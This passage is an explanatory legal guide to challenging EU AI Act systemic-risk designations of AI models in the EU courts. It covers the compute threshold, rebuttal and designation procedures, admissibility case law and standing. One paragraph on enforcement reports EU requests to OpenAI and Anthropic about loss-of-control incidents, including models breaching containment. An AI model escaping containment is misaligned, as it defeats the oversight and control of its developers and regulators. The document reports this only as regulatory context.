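# Challenging an EU systemic-risk designation of an AI model in court

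## What is a systemic-risk designation, and who decides it?

A systemic-risk designation is a decision by the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), to classify a particular general-purpose AI model as a model "with systemic risk". General-purpose AI models are the large models behind chatbots and many other products. They are regulated by Chapter V of the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties under the Act to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages.

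Most large models enter the systemic-risk class without a designation. Once the computing power used to train a model passes a fixed threshold, the model belongs to the class automatically by law, and the Commission makes no decision unless the developer objects. A company that wants to go to court must therefore first establish how its model entered the class, because the EU courts review decisions and in many cases the Commission will not have made one.

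The Commission's 2021 proposal graded AI by the danger of its uses. The European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) later added Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), the law as adopted regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

### Which models the rules cover

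Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before their release on the market. A model is also narrower than the product a customer sees. According to the European Commission's Q&A on the Act, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on GPT models.

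The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model contains no numerical threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide one. As a rule of thumb, they treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps a computer carries out) and if it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model of one billion parameters on a large body of data takes roughly this much computation. The facts about a particular model can override the rule in either direction. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, because it does one narrow job. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's judges can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has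 said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

The duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trade mark. They apply wherever the company has its seat, but a provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing the model on the market.

Article 3(65) defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. Examples in Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, include lower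 barriers to making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

Designation depends largely on whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This standard is relative, and the Commission expects in its guidelines that it will rise as models improve. An unchanged model could therefore clearly meet the standard one year and be behind the most advanced models two years later.

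Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, with some relief for open-source releases. Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models, and Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces most of its wording:

- to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
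- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- to document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them to the authorities without undue delay;
- to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

These duties last for the model's whole lifecycle, which in the Commission's view begins with the large pre-training run, before release. Later versions that the same provider develops from that run count as the same model. Open-source providers lose their exemption from the documentation duties if their model is in the systemic-risk class. Until European technical standards exist, a provider may rely on an approved code of practice to show that it complies.

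### The Commission, its advisers and the courts

Only the Commission enforces Chapter V of the AI Act. National authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act but have no role in deciding whether a model presents systemic risk. Within the Commission, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models and handles this work. The Office has no separate legal identity, so a designation is a Commission decision and the Commission is the defendant if a company sues.

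A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office. It has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission appointed them in June 2026, in their personal capacity. The panel cannot designate a model itself, but it can send the AI Office a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission then decides whether to act.

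Two courts in Luxembourg, both part of the Court of Justice of the European Union, can review what the Commission does. The General Court hears companies' cases first. The losing side can appeal to the higher court, the Court of Justice, but only on points of law, so the General Court's findings of fact normally stand.

A company would challenge a designation through an action for annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which asks the court to declare an EU measure void. The Treaty allows four grounds. Lack of competence means that the institution had no power to adopt the measure. Infringement of an essential procedural requirement covers faults in how the institution reached its decision, such as a failure to give reasons. Infringement of the Treaties, or of any rule of law relating to their application, is the broadest ground and covers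 misreadings of the AI Act, factual errors, and breaches of general principles such as proportionality. Misuse of powers means that the institution used a power for a purpose other than the one it was given for. Judges who find one of these faults can annul the decision, but they cannot reclassify the model themselves. OpenAI has already used this route in a trade mark dispute, Case T-555/25, in which it asked the General Court to annul a decision of the EU's Intellectual Property Office.

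### Entry by law: the compute presumption

Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions: (a) it has high-impact capabilities, or (b) the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. Mishcon de Reya's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the article with its recitals.

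Point (a) would be hard to apply on its own, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model matches the most advanced ones. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The count is cumulative and, according to Recital 111, includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before deployment. The threshold is a hundred times higher than the one in the guidelines for general-purpose models. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to change it when technical progress makes that necessary. The Commission would do so by delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that the Parliament and the Council can block.

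Two hypothetical language models illustrate the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The first takes 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a figure the Commission's guidelines use as a sample entry for a notification. It joins the systemic-risk class as soon as its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and from then on its provider must meet the Article 55 duties, although no official has assessed the model. The second takes 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure in the guidelines' example of a text model that is likely to be general-purpose. Its provider has only the ordinary documentation and copyright duties, unless the Commission designates the model.

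The legal test is still capability, and compute is only evidence of it. A developer with very efficient methods might use less than 10²⁵ FLOP to build a model that rivals the best, and under the wording of point (a) that model would also belong to the class. In practice, its provider would have no benchmark to measure it against. The Commission may add benchmarks by delegated act, but its guidelines recognise only two triggers for a notification without such an act: the compute threshold, and a sufficiently large modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. An efficient model below the threshold would therefore realistically enter the class only by designation.

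### Notification and rebuttal

Article 52 sets out the procedure. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the current wording, which the Digital Omnibus amendments of July 2026 did not change.

The process starts with the provider, which must notify the Commission under Article 52(1) without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition in point (a) or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The second trigger makes the deadline much earlier, because developers reserve computing capacity well before a large training run and so can know in advance how much they will use. The Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run starts and, if the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, to notify within two weeks of making it. A provider whose estimate is below that threshold must keep monitoring its compute use and notify the Commission if the total later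 exceeds it. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the provider calculated it.

Article 52(2) lets the provider submit, with its notification, "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, although it meets the condition, exceptionally presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof. Because these arguments accompany the notification, the provider may have to make its case about a model it has not yet trained, using forecasts instead of results.

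The Commission then accepts or rejects the arguments, and gives reasons either way. If it accepts them, the model is no longer classified as a systemic-risk model, and the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the information turns out to have been seriously incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then change its acceptance to a rejection. It can also designate the model later on other criteria. If the Commission rejects the arguments, Article 52(3) provides that the model "shall be considered" a systemic-risk model. The rejection confirms a status the model already had, and in the Commission's reading, filing a rebuttal does not suspend the duties in the meantime.

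### Designation by decision

The Act provides for designation in two situations, one of which is a failure to notify. If the Commission learns of a model that presents systemic risks and has not been notified of it, the last sentence of Article 52(1) allows it to designate the model. The Commission connects this power with a breach by the provider: the model met the condition in point (a), the company did not notify the Commission, and the Commission designates the model and may also fine the company.

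The other situation needs no breach. Under Article 52(4) the Commission may designate a model on its own initiative, or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, if the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the models in point (a). Such a model can lie below the compute threshold, and its provider may have done everything the law asked of it. The Commission must base the decision on the criteria in Annex XIII to the Act, of which there are seven:

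- the number of parameters, the numerical values that a model acquires in training;
- the quality or size of the training data set, for example in tokens, the word fragments into which developers split text;
- the amount of computation used for training, or stand-ins for it such as the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of the training;
- the types of input and output, such as text to text or text to image, together with the state of the art for each type and any special kinds of data, such as biological sequences;
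- benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including how many tasks it can do without further training, how well it adapts to new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use;
- whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach, which the annex presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it;
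- the number of registered end-users.

The annex doesn't weight these criteria or set a minimum score. Recital 111 calls for "an overall assessment", which leaves the Commission wide room for judgement. A designation could rest mainly on what a model can do. The Commission has indicated that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. A designation could also rest largely on reach. A popular model that businesses can use through an online interface could plausibly have 10,000 business users, though the presumption settles only that one criterion. The Commission can also amend the annex by delegated act, which gives it some control over the test it applies.

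How a model comes to be classified as having systemic risk determines when the provider's duties start and whether the provider can later request a reassessment. The starting dates below follow the Commission's interpretation in its guidelines, which no court has yet examined.

| Route into the class | Commission decision | Start of the duties | Reassessment under Article 52(5) |
|---|---|---|---|
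| Model meets the condition in point (a), no rebuttal | None | When the model meets the condition | Not available |
| Rebuttal fails, Article 52(3) | Rejection | When the model meets the condition | Not available |
| Provider failed to notify, Article 52(1) | Designation | When the model met the condition | Not available |
| Annex XIII criteria, Article 52(4) | Designation | When the provider learns of the decision | At the earliest after six months |

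A designation based on the Annex XIII criteria changes the provider's legal position from the day of the decision, whereas a designation after a failure to notify also covers the period before it. In that case, the provider may learn that it has been in breach of Article 55 for months.

Only a provider whose model the Commission designated under Article 52(4) can ask for reassessment. Its request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, so it cannot simply repeat that the Commission was wrong in the first place. The Commission must take the request into account, but it "may decide" whether to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The procedure suits a provider whose model is no longer among the most advanced, but it does little for one that believes its designation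 was wrong from the start. That provider would more naturally turn to the courts.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. The list is to include models classified by law rather than by Commission designation, so a model's presence on it would not prove that the Commission had designated it.

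### Where things stand in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information and documents, obtaining access to models for evaluation, requiring corrective measures, and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

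The AI Office has begun to use these powers. At the scientific panel's meeting on 23 November 2026, it briefed members on its first enforcement actions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Members had already contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The AI Office asked both companies about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. Article 55 governs these matters, so the requests suggest that the AI Office regards the companies' leading models as already in the systemic-risk class, though the Commission has not publicly confirmed this.

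By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no decision designating a model under the AI Act. Neither the list that Article 52(6) requires nor any delegated act changing the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP had come to light. The Commission could conceivably have kept a decision confidential, but a simpler explanation is that the compute presumption covers the largest models without a designation decision, and that the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

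The EU has designated one well-known AI product, but under a different law. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines. This was the first such designation of an AI chatbot, according to Hajdari (2026) in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. A service qualifies if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* reports that all three services had declared numbers above that threshold. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. The most debatable point was whether a chatbot is a search engine. The Commission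 reasoned that ChatGPT responds to users' queries "including by searching the web", and is therefore a hybrid service that meets the DSA's definition.

OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. The DSA's term "systemic risks" can be confused with the AI Act's, but it refers to risks that arise from a service, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors and elections. The designation applies to ChatGPT as a service and does not place any GPT model in the AI Act's systemic-risk class. The Commission did not have to assess what the models can do.

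A court challenge to the DSA decision would be the first about the designation of an AI product, but none is publicly known. Amazon, Zalando, Google Shopping and several pornography sites are among those that have challenged their designations, according to a survey of the litigation by Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*, updated on 18 October 2026. The survey does not list OpenAI, and no report of a challenge by the company had appeared by early December, although a recently filed case can take some weeks to become public.

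## Which steps in the procedure can be challenged in court?

An action for annulment must target a particular act. If the act is of the wrong kind, the EU courts dismiss the case as inadmissible without deciding whether the Commission was right. No court has yet applied this test to the AI Act. General EU case law suggests that a provider could challenge a designation and probably also the rejection of a rebuttal, in which the provider argues that a model above the compute threshold exceptionally presents no systemic risk. It could not challenge automatic classification by law, because the Commission adopts no act in that case.

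### The test from IBM v Commission

The leading case is IBM v Commission (Case 60/81), which the Court of Justice decided in 1981. After investigating IBM's marketing practices for several years, the Commission wrote to the company in December 1980 that it had opened competition proceedings. It enclosed a statement of objections, the document that sets out the Commission's case and invites a reply. IBM asked the Court to annul these measures. It argued, among other things, that the members of the Commission had not decided collectively and that most of the conduct had taken place outside Europe.

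The Court looked at the substance of the measures and largely disregarded their form. A company can challenge a measure if its legal effects bind the company and can affect its interests "by bringing about a distinct change in his legal position". Whether a document is a letter or is headed "decision" therefore does not determine whether it can be challenged.

IBM's case failed because the measures it challenged were preparatory. When a procedure has several stages, a company can in principle challenge only the final measure that sets out the institution's definitive position. IBM had to defend itself and faced a possible fine, but the Court regarded these as ordinary effects of a procedural step.

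A company can still raise defects in a preparatory step when it challenges the final decision. The Court of First Instance, as the General Court was then called, followed this approach in *Cimenteries CBR SA* (1992), where cement producers complained that the Commission had refused them access to its entire file. They could not challenge the refusal separately, but they could rely on any breach of their rights of defence in a case against the final decision. Suing too early does not help, because under *Automec Srl v Commission of the European Communities* an applicant that has challenged a preparatory measure cannot redirect its case at a later act that the institution adopts while the case is pending.

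The IBM judgment allows an exception for a measure that concludes a special procedure separate from the one leading to the main decision. In AKZO Chemie (Case 53/85), for example, the Court of Justice let a company challenge a Commission decision to give the company's confidential documents to a complainant, even though the main investigation was still running.

Purely confirmatory acts also fail the test, because an earlier decision has already fixed the applicant's position. An act is confirmatory if it contains nothing new compared with the earlier decision and the institution did not re-examine the applicant's situation before adopting it. Without this rule, a company that had missed the deadline for going to court could write to the Commission, receive a refusal and challenge the refusal. In *UIC v Commission* (2024), for example, the International Union of Railways had asked for a review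 of its exclusion from a call for proposals but offered no new facts. The reply merely confirmed the exclusion, and the General Court dismissed the action.

Substantial new facts can oblige an institution to reconsider even a final decision, and the result is then a new act. Applicants often fail to show such facts. In *Compañía Internacional de Pesca y Derivados (Inpesca) SA v Commission* (2001), the Court of First Instance found an action over a request to reconsider a decision on aid for building fishing vessels inadmissible. In *Zunis Holding* (Case C-480/93 P), a newspaper article prompted the applicants to contact the Commission about a closed case. The Court of Justice held that the article was not a new fact, based on the wording of the Commission's original decision.

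### Apple v Commission

In July 2026 the General Court applied the test to the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Under that law the Commission designates large technology companies as "gatekeepers" for particular services that connect businesses with consumers, such as app stores. Like the AI Act, the DMA sets numerical thresholds, bases a presumption on them, and lets the company argue that the presumption is wrong in its case.

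In July 2023, Apple notified the Commission of four services: the App Store, iOS, Safari and iMessage. It argued that iMessage was not a "number-independent interpersonal communications service", the category of messaging service that the DMA covers, and that even if it was, it did not meet the conditions for designation. On 5 September 2023, the Commission designated Apple for the first three services and opened a market investigation into iMessage. It closed that investigation in February 2024 without a designation. However, the reasoning of all three decisions classified iMessage as a messaging service covered by the DMA.

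In *Apple Inc. v European Commission* (2026), the General Court dismissed all three of Apple's actions challenging that classification. It held that Apple could not challenge the classification of iMessage or the decisions to open and close the investigation. The designation itself was reviewable, and the court rejected on the merits Apple's argument that its five app stores are separate services. The court also refused to consider whether one of the DMA's interoperability duties is unlawful, because it found that this duty was not sufficiently connected with the designation decision.

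The General Court explained that only the operative part of a decision, which states what the institution has decided, can produce legal effects. Judges review the reasoning only where it forms the essential basis for the operative part or could change its substance. The operative part of Apple's designation did not list iMessage, and the DMA imposes no duties in relation to a service until the Commission lists it.

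Apple objected that rivals could use the classification to demand a designation later, and that the Commission would not have to examine the point again. The court answered that the Commission would have to make a fresh assessment. Apple also feared that national telecoms regulators would rely on the classification, but the court found that they were not bound by it. Finally, Apple argued that if it could not challenge the classification, it would have no effective remedy, contrary to Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The court accepted that judges must interpret the test in light of this right, but held that they cannot set the test aside. It did not decide whether the opening of the investigation was also a preparatory act.

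Apple could appeal the judgment on points of law within two months and ten days of being notified of it, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *the General Court dismisses Apple’s actions regarding its designation as a gatekeeper* (2026). It is unclear from public reports whether Apple did, so the judgment may not be final.

For AI providers, the judgment makes it hard to contest an unwelcome finding in a favourable decision. Suppose the Commission accepts a rebuttal but writes in its reasons that the model has high-impact capabilities. The model leaves the systemic-risk class, and the provider no longer has the extra duties. Under the approach in Apple, the provider could not ask the court to remove the finding, even if customers or regulators outside the EU began to quote it. A provider also could not challenge a letter that merely opened an inquiry into whether to designate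 its model. The judgment helps the Commission much less when a decision leaves a provider with duties it would not otherwise have.

### The AI Act's procedure, step by step

The ratings below are estimates based on the wording of the AI Act and on case law about other legislation.

| Step | Does an action for annulment look admissible? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Classification by law, Article 51(1)(a) | No | Very high |
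| Rejection of a rebuttal, Article 52(3) | Probably | Fairly high |
| Designation on the Annex XIII criteria, Article 52(4) | Yes | Very high |
| Designation after a failure to notify, Article 52(1) | Yes | High |
| Refusal to reassess, Article 52(5) | Possibly, if the request contained substantial new facts | Low |
| Designation maintained after reassessment, Article 52(5) | Yes | High |
| Publication on the list, Article 52(6) | Usually not | Moderate |
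| Alert from the scientific panel | No | Very high |
| Commission guidelines | No | High |

Designation under Article 52(4) easily meets the IBM test. In the preamble, the European Commission's *Recital 111* refers to "individual decisions designating" a model, and the provider's extra duties begin only when it learns of the decision. In Apple, the court traced a gatekeeper's duties to the DMA itself and not to the designation decision, which the Commission could cite in its defence. But the court was deciding whether Apple could challenge one of those duties in the same case, and it also described designation as a precondition for the duties. Being a precondition is enough for the designation to change a company's legal position.

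It is slightly less clear whether a provider can challenge a designation made after it failed to notify the Commission. In the Commission's view, the provider's duties began when its model met the legal condition, so the Commission could argue that the designation only records an existing status. This argument looks weak, because the designation settles a disputed status through a formal decision that the Commission was free not to take. According to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, the Commission should be "empowered to designate" such models, and Article 52(1) provides that it "may decide" to do so.

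If the Commission reassesses a designated model and keeps the designation, it adopts a new act. According to the summary of the UIC case, a decision is not confirmatory if it follows a re-examination and rests on new factors. The decision also has its own effect, because the provider must wait six months before requesting another reassessment. A provider that did not challenge the original designation in time could therefore challenge the later decision. It would have to show that the Commission was wrong when it adopted that later decision, because judges assess an act on the facts and law at the time of its adoption, as the General Court recalled in Apple.

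A refusal to reassess is much harder to classify, because Article 52(5) provides only that the Commission "may decide" to reassess. If the request repeats old arguments, the refusal confirms the designation and an action against it would fail, as it did in UIC. A provider with new evidence, such as benchmark results showing that newer models have far overtaken its own, has a better case. It could argue that the courts must be able to review the Commission's view of what counts as a new reason, because otherwise the Commission could preserve an outdated designation by declining every request. The Commission would reply that the provider has no right to a reassessment, so a refusal takes nothing away from it. The provider's argument seems somewhat stronger, but much depends on how the court reads "may decide".

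Adding a model to the published list of systemic-risk models normally creates no new duty and only makes public a status the model already has. The Court of Justice's judgment in *Jean-Marie Le Pen v European Parliament* (2005) supports treating a list entry as unchallengeable. The European Parliament had "taken note" that a member was disqualified from office under national law, and the Court held that this measure could not be challenged.

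A provider might be able to challenge an entry on the list if the model appeared there without a notification or a designation. For a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the compute threshold, such an entry would be the only evidence that the Commission had placed it in the class. A court that looks at substance might well treat the entry as a designation. The provider might have a separate case about confidentiality. Article 52(6) protects trade secrets, and a decision to publish information over the provider's objection could fall under the exception that the Court applied in AKZO Chemie.

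An alert from the scientific panel is a preparatory step, because the Commission is free not to act on it. If the designation repeats a mistake from the alert, the provider can raise that mistake when challenging the designation in court.

The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models are not binding, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #27* by the law firm Freshfields, and their practical influence would probably not make them open to challenge. In *Vereniging Prodifarma e.a. v Commission of the European Communities* (1990), a member of the Commission had written to a member state about whether, in his opinion, an agreement between companies complied with competition law. The Court of First Instance held that the letter had no binding effects and could not be challenged, although the member state took account of it when adopting a national measure. An AI provider that disagrees with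 the guidelines, for instance about when its duties begin, would need to wait for a decision that applies them.

### Duties without a decision

Only point (b) in the European Commission's *Article 51* depends on "a decision of the Commission", so a provider whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP acquires the Article 55 duties without any act that it could ask the court to annul. The thresholds in the Digital Markets Act also create a presumption, but a company's duties apply only to services that the Commission has listed in a designation decision, so every gatekeeper has a decision to challenge.

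A letter from the AI Office probably could not be challenged. If the Office merely wrote that it considered a model to be above the threshold, the letter would not change the provider's duties and would resemble the opinion in Prodifarma.

A provider that files a rebuttal should get a decision it can challenge, because the Commission must accept or reject its arguments. To decide whether a refusal can be challenged, EU courts generally look at the nature of the measure the applicant requested. Accepting the rebuttal would change the provider's legal position by ending the extra duties, so a rejection should be open to challenge too.

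The Commission could reasonably respond that a rejection only confirms a status the model already had, so the provider's obligations are the same before and after it. It could add that, as in Le Pen, it was only taking note of a consequence that the law had already produced.

That comparison is imperfect because the Parliament noted a disqualification that followed from national law, whereas the Commission assesses the model itself and can release the provider. A rejection also isn't confirmatory in the technical sense, because there is no earlier decision to confirm. The Court of Justice drew a similar distinction in Greencore (Case C-123/03 P), where the Commission had refunded an overpaid sum without interest and later refused to pay the interest. The refund had not been a decision to refuse interest, so the later refusal did not confirm one. The right to an effective remedy also favours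 the provider. After Apple, it cannot replace the IBM test, but it would give a court choosing between two plausible readings of Article 52(3) a reason to prefer the one that allows review.

To keep this route open, a provider must submit its arguments with the notification. The Act doesn't provide for a later rebuttal. A provider that notifies without arguments may have no decision to contest. It could still write to the Commission afterwards, but the Commission might reply that the Act does not require it to rule on a late submission.

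Some providers may dispute the presumption earlier, by arguing that their training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP. On that view, they would have no reason to notify the Commission. If the Commission disagreed and designated the model under Article 52(1), they could challenge that decision but would also risk a fine for failing to notify.

### After a rejected rebuttal

The law firm Quinn Emanuel contrasts a provider that contests its classification in its notification with a designated provider, which must wait six months to request reassessment. Despite the wait, the designated provider has a second chance that Article 52(5) does not give to a provider whose rebuttal failed.

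The gap matters once newer models have far overtaken the provider's own. A provider whose model the Commission had designated under Article 52(4) could present that change as a new reason. A model that had entered the class through the compute presumption would still have training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP, so the presumption would continue to apply unless the Commission raised the threshold.

The guidelines also describe no procedure for turning a rejection into an acceptance, although the Commission can later turn an acceptance into a rejection. Under the DMA, by contrast, a gatekeeper can ask at any time for its designation to be reconsidered if the facts behind it have changed substantially or if the decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, as the General Court noted in Apple.

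The provider's main remedy is therefore an action for annulment against the rejection, and missing the deadline would be unwise. If substantial new facts emerge later, the provider can still ask the Commission to reconsider under the general case law, without relying on Article 52(5). If the Commission re-examines the model and again refuses the request, the provider can challenge that new decision. If the Commission refuses to re-examine the model, the provider would have to prove that its facts are both new and substantial. The progress of rival models may well qualify, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced models". The Commission could answer that, under the guidelines, this comparison is made at the time of notification, and that the legislature deliberately limited reassessment to designated models.

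A provider could also argue that it is unjustified to give two equally outdated models different prospects of leaving the class solely because one entered by designation and the other by compute. But the wording of Article 52(5) is clear, and judges would find it hard to extend it to rejected rebuttals by interpretation alone.

### When the Commission does not answer

Article 265 TFEU provides a separate remedy, the action for failure to act, when an EU institution unlawfully remains inactive. The applicant must first formally call on the institution to act. If the institution has not defined its position within two months, the applicant has two further months to bring the case. A company can use this route only for an act that the institution had a duty to adopt and that would concern the company itself. Recommendations and opinions are excluded.

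An action for failure to act is most promising when the Commission leaves a rebuttal unanswered. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 lays down procedures for model evaluations and fines, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains, but it does not cover rebuttals. Delay would hurt the provider, because on the Commission's reading the provider's duties continue throughout. An action for annulment would not help, since under *Greencore* an institution's silence is not a challengeable act. The same rule also protects the provider, because if the Commission eventually sends an express rejection, it cannot argue that its earlier silence was the real decision and that the provider should have challenged it sooner.

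Even a successful case would only oblige the Commission to decide, and it could still reject the rebuttal. A provider also cannot use Article 265 to contest an answer it dislikes. The Court of Justice explained in *Irish Cement Limited v Commission of the European Communities* (1988) that failure to act means failure to take a decision or define a position, and does not cover adopting a measure different from the one the applicant wanted.

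The Commission can sometimes end a failure-to-act case by sending a letter that cannot be challenged. Guérin Automobiles, a French company, brought a failure-to-act claim together with a challenge to two Commission letters. The Court of First Instance found that it no longer needed to rule on the first claim and that the second was inadmissible, according to the Court of Justice's judgment on the company's appeal. An AI provider could face the same result if the Commission responded to its action with a draft rejection and invited comments. The draft would define a position for the time being, but it could not be annulled because it would be a preparatory step. The provider would have to submit comments and press for a final decision.

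Article 265 has a narrower use when a provider requests reassessment. The Commission must take the request into account, so a provider that receives no reply could argue that the Commission has not done so. The provider probably could not demand the reassessment itself, because Article 52(5) leaves that to the Commission's discretion. A competitor that wanted the Commission to designate a rival's model would have an even weaker claim, because Article 52(4) allows but does not oblige the Commission to designate models.

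## Who may bring the case, and by when?

The provider of a designated model is automatically entitled to challenge the designation, wherever it is based, but has only about ten weeks to file. Other companies and members of the public must first show that the decision singles them out, and most cannot. One rival company met this requirement in September 2026, in a case under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). That ruling is the best available guide to what an AI company could do about a decision on a competitor's model.

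### Three gateways in the Treaty

Member states and the main EU institutions can bring an action for annulment without explaining how the measure affects them. Companies and individuals need standing, which is the right to bring the particular case. The fourth paragraph of Article 263 TFEU, which a judgment on EUR-Lex recites, lets them challenge:

- an act addressed to them;
- an act of direct and individual concern to them, whoever its addressee is;
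- a regulatory act that is of direct concern to them and does not entail implementing measures.

A measure directly concerns an applicant if it changes the applicant's legal position and leaves no real choice to whoever carries it out. This can be hard to judge when a second authority is involved. The European Data Protection Board, a body of national privacy regulators, adopted a decision about WhatsApp, and the Irish regulator then fined the company €225 million. The General Court held in 2022 that the Board's decision did not directly concern WhatsApp, because the company could contest the Irish decision in the Irish courts. The Court of Justice has since made direct challenges possible, according to De Bandt's *WhatsApp Ireland ruling in case C-97/23 P unlocks direct challenges*. Direct concern is easier to judge for an AI Act designation, because no national authority acts between the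 Commission and the provider.

Individual concern is the harder condition. The test comes from Plaumann v Commission (Case 25/62), which the Court of Justice decided in 1963. Plaumann, a German importer of clementines, challenged the Commission's refusal to let Germany reduce the customs duty on them. The company lost because anyone could start importing clementines. The Court held that a decision individually concerns someone other than its addressee only if it affects them because of "certain attributes which are peculiar to them" or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else, just as the addressee is set apart.

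Size and financial loss do not satisfy this test by themselves. Burelli (2026), in *Judicial Protection in the EU Energy Market*, analyses two judgments of June 2025 on the energy suppliers RWE and Uniper. The EU's energy agency had temporarily lowered the maximum price on two electricity balancing platforms from a technical limit of about €99,999 per megawatt-hour to €15,000. Both companies were major suppliers and pointed to investments that the cap had devalued. The General Court held that the cap affected them in the same way as every other supplier, so it did not concern them individually.

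There has been pressure to relax the test. In *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 12 June 2025*, Emiliou invited the Court of Justice to reconsider it in tobacco companies' challenge to new EU rules on heated tobacco. The Court kept the Plaumann formula but found that the companies met it, overturning the General Court. Burelli concludes that the Court of Justice now applies the formula more flexibly than the General Court does. Since the General Court hears companies' cases first, an outsider might have to lose there and appeal to benefit from that flexibility.

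The remaining gateway does not require individual concern, but it covers only regulatory acts, meaning acts of general application other than legislation, that need no implementing measures. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2024), for example, an association of steel importers contested anti-dumping duties, which customs authorities have to collect, and the case depended on direct and individual concern. A designation concerns one provider's model, so it is not a regulatory act, and an outsider who wants to challenge one must pass the Plaumann test. The regulatory gateway could matter for a delegated act that changed the compute threshold for every provider.

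### The designated provider

The Commission addresses a designation to the provider, so the provider does not have to prove direct or individual concern. The same should hold for a provider whose rebuttal the Commission rejects.

The Treaty opens the courts to "any natural or legal person", and companies from outside the EU regularly use them to challenge designations. Agence Europe's *EU General Court rules that TikTok is ‘gatekeeper’ for purposes of DMA* reports that ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, sued two months after the Commission designated it under the DMA. The American group Meta won in part, according to Agence Europe's *General Court annuls designation of Meta as gatekeeper only as regards Marketplace* (2026). An American or Chinese AI developer can likewise sue in its own name, without acting through the authorised representative that the AI Act requires it to appoint.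 It needs an independent lawyer entitled to practise in a court of an EU or European Economic Area state, so its in-house counsel cannot sign the application.

Large developers often consist of several companies, and the one named in the decision should be the applicant. A parent or sister company not named in it would have to show direct and individual concern, like any other third party.

The provider can go straight to the General Court. Companies must challenge individual decisions by some EU agencies at a board of appeal before going to court, but the AI Act creates no such board for Commission decisions on AI models.

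### Companies that build on the model

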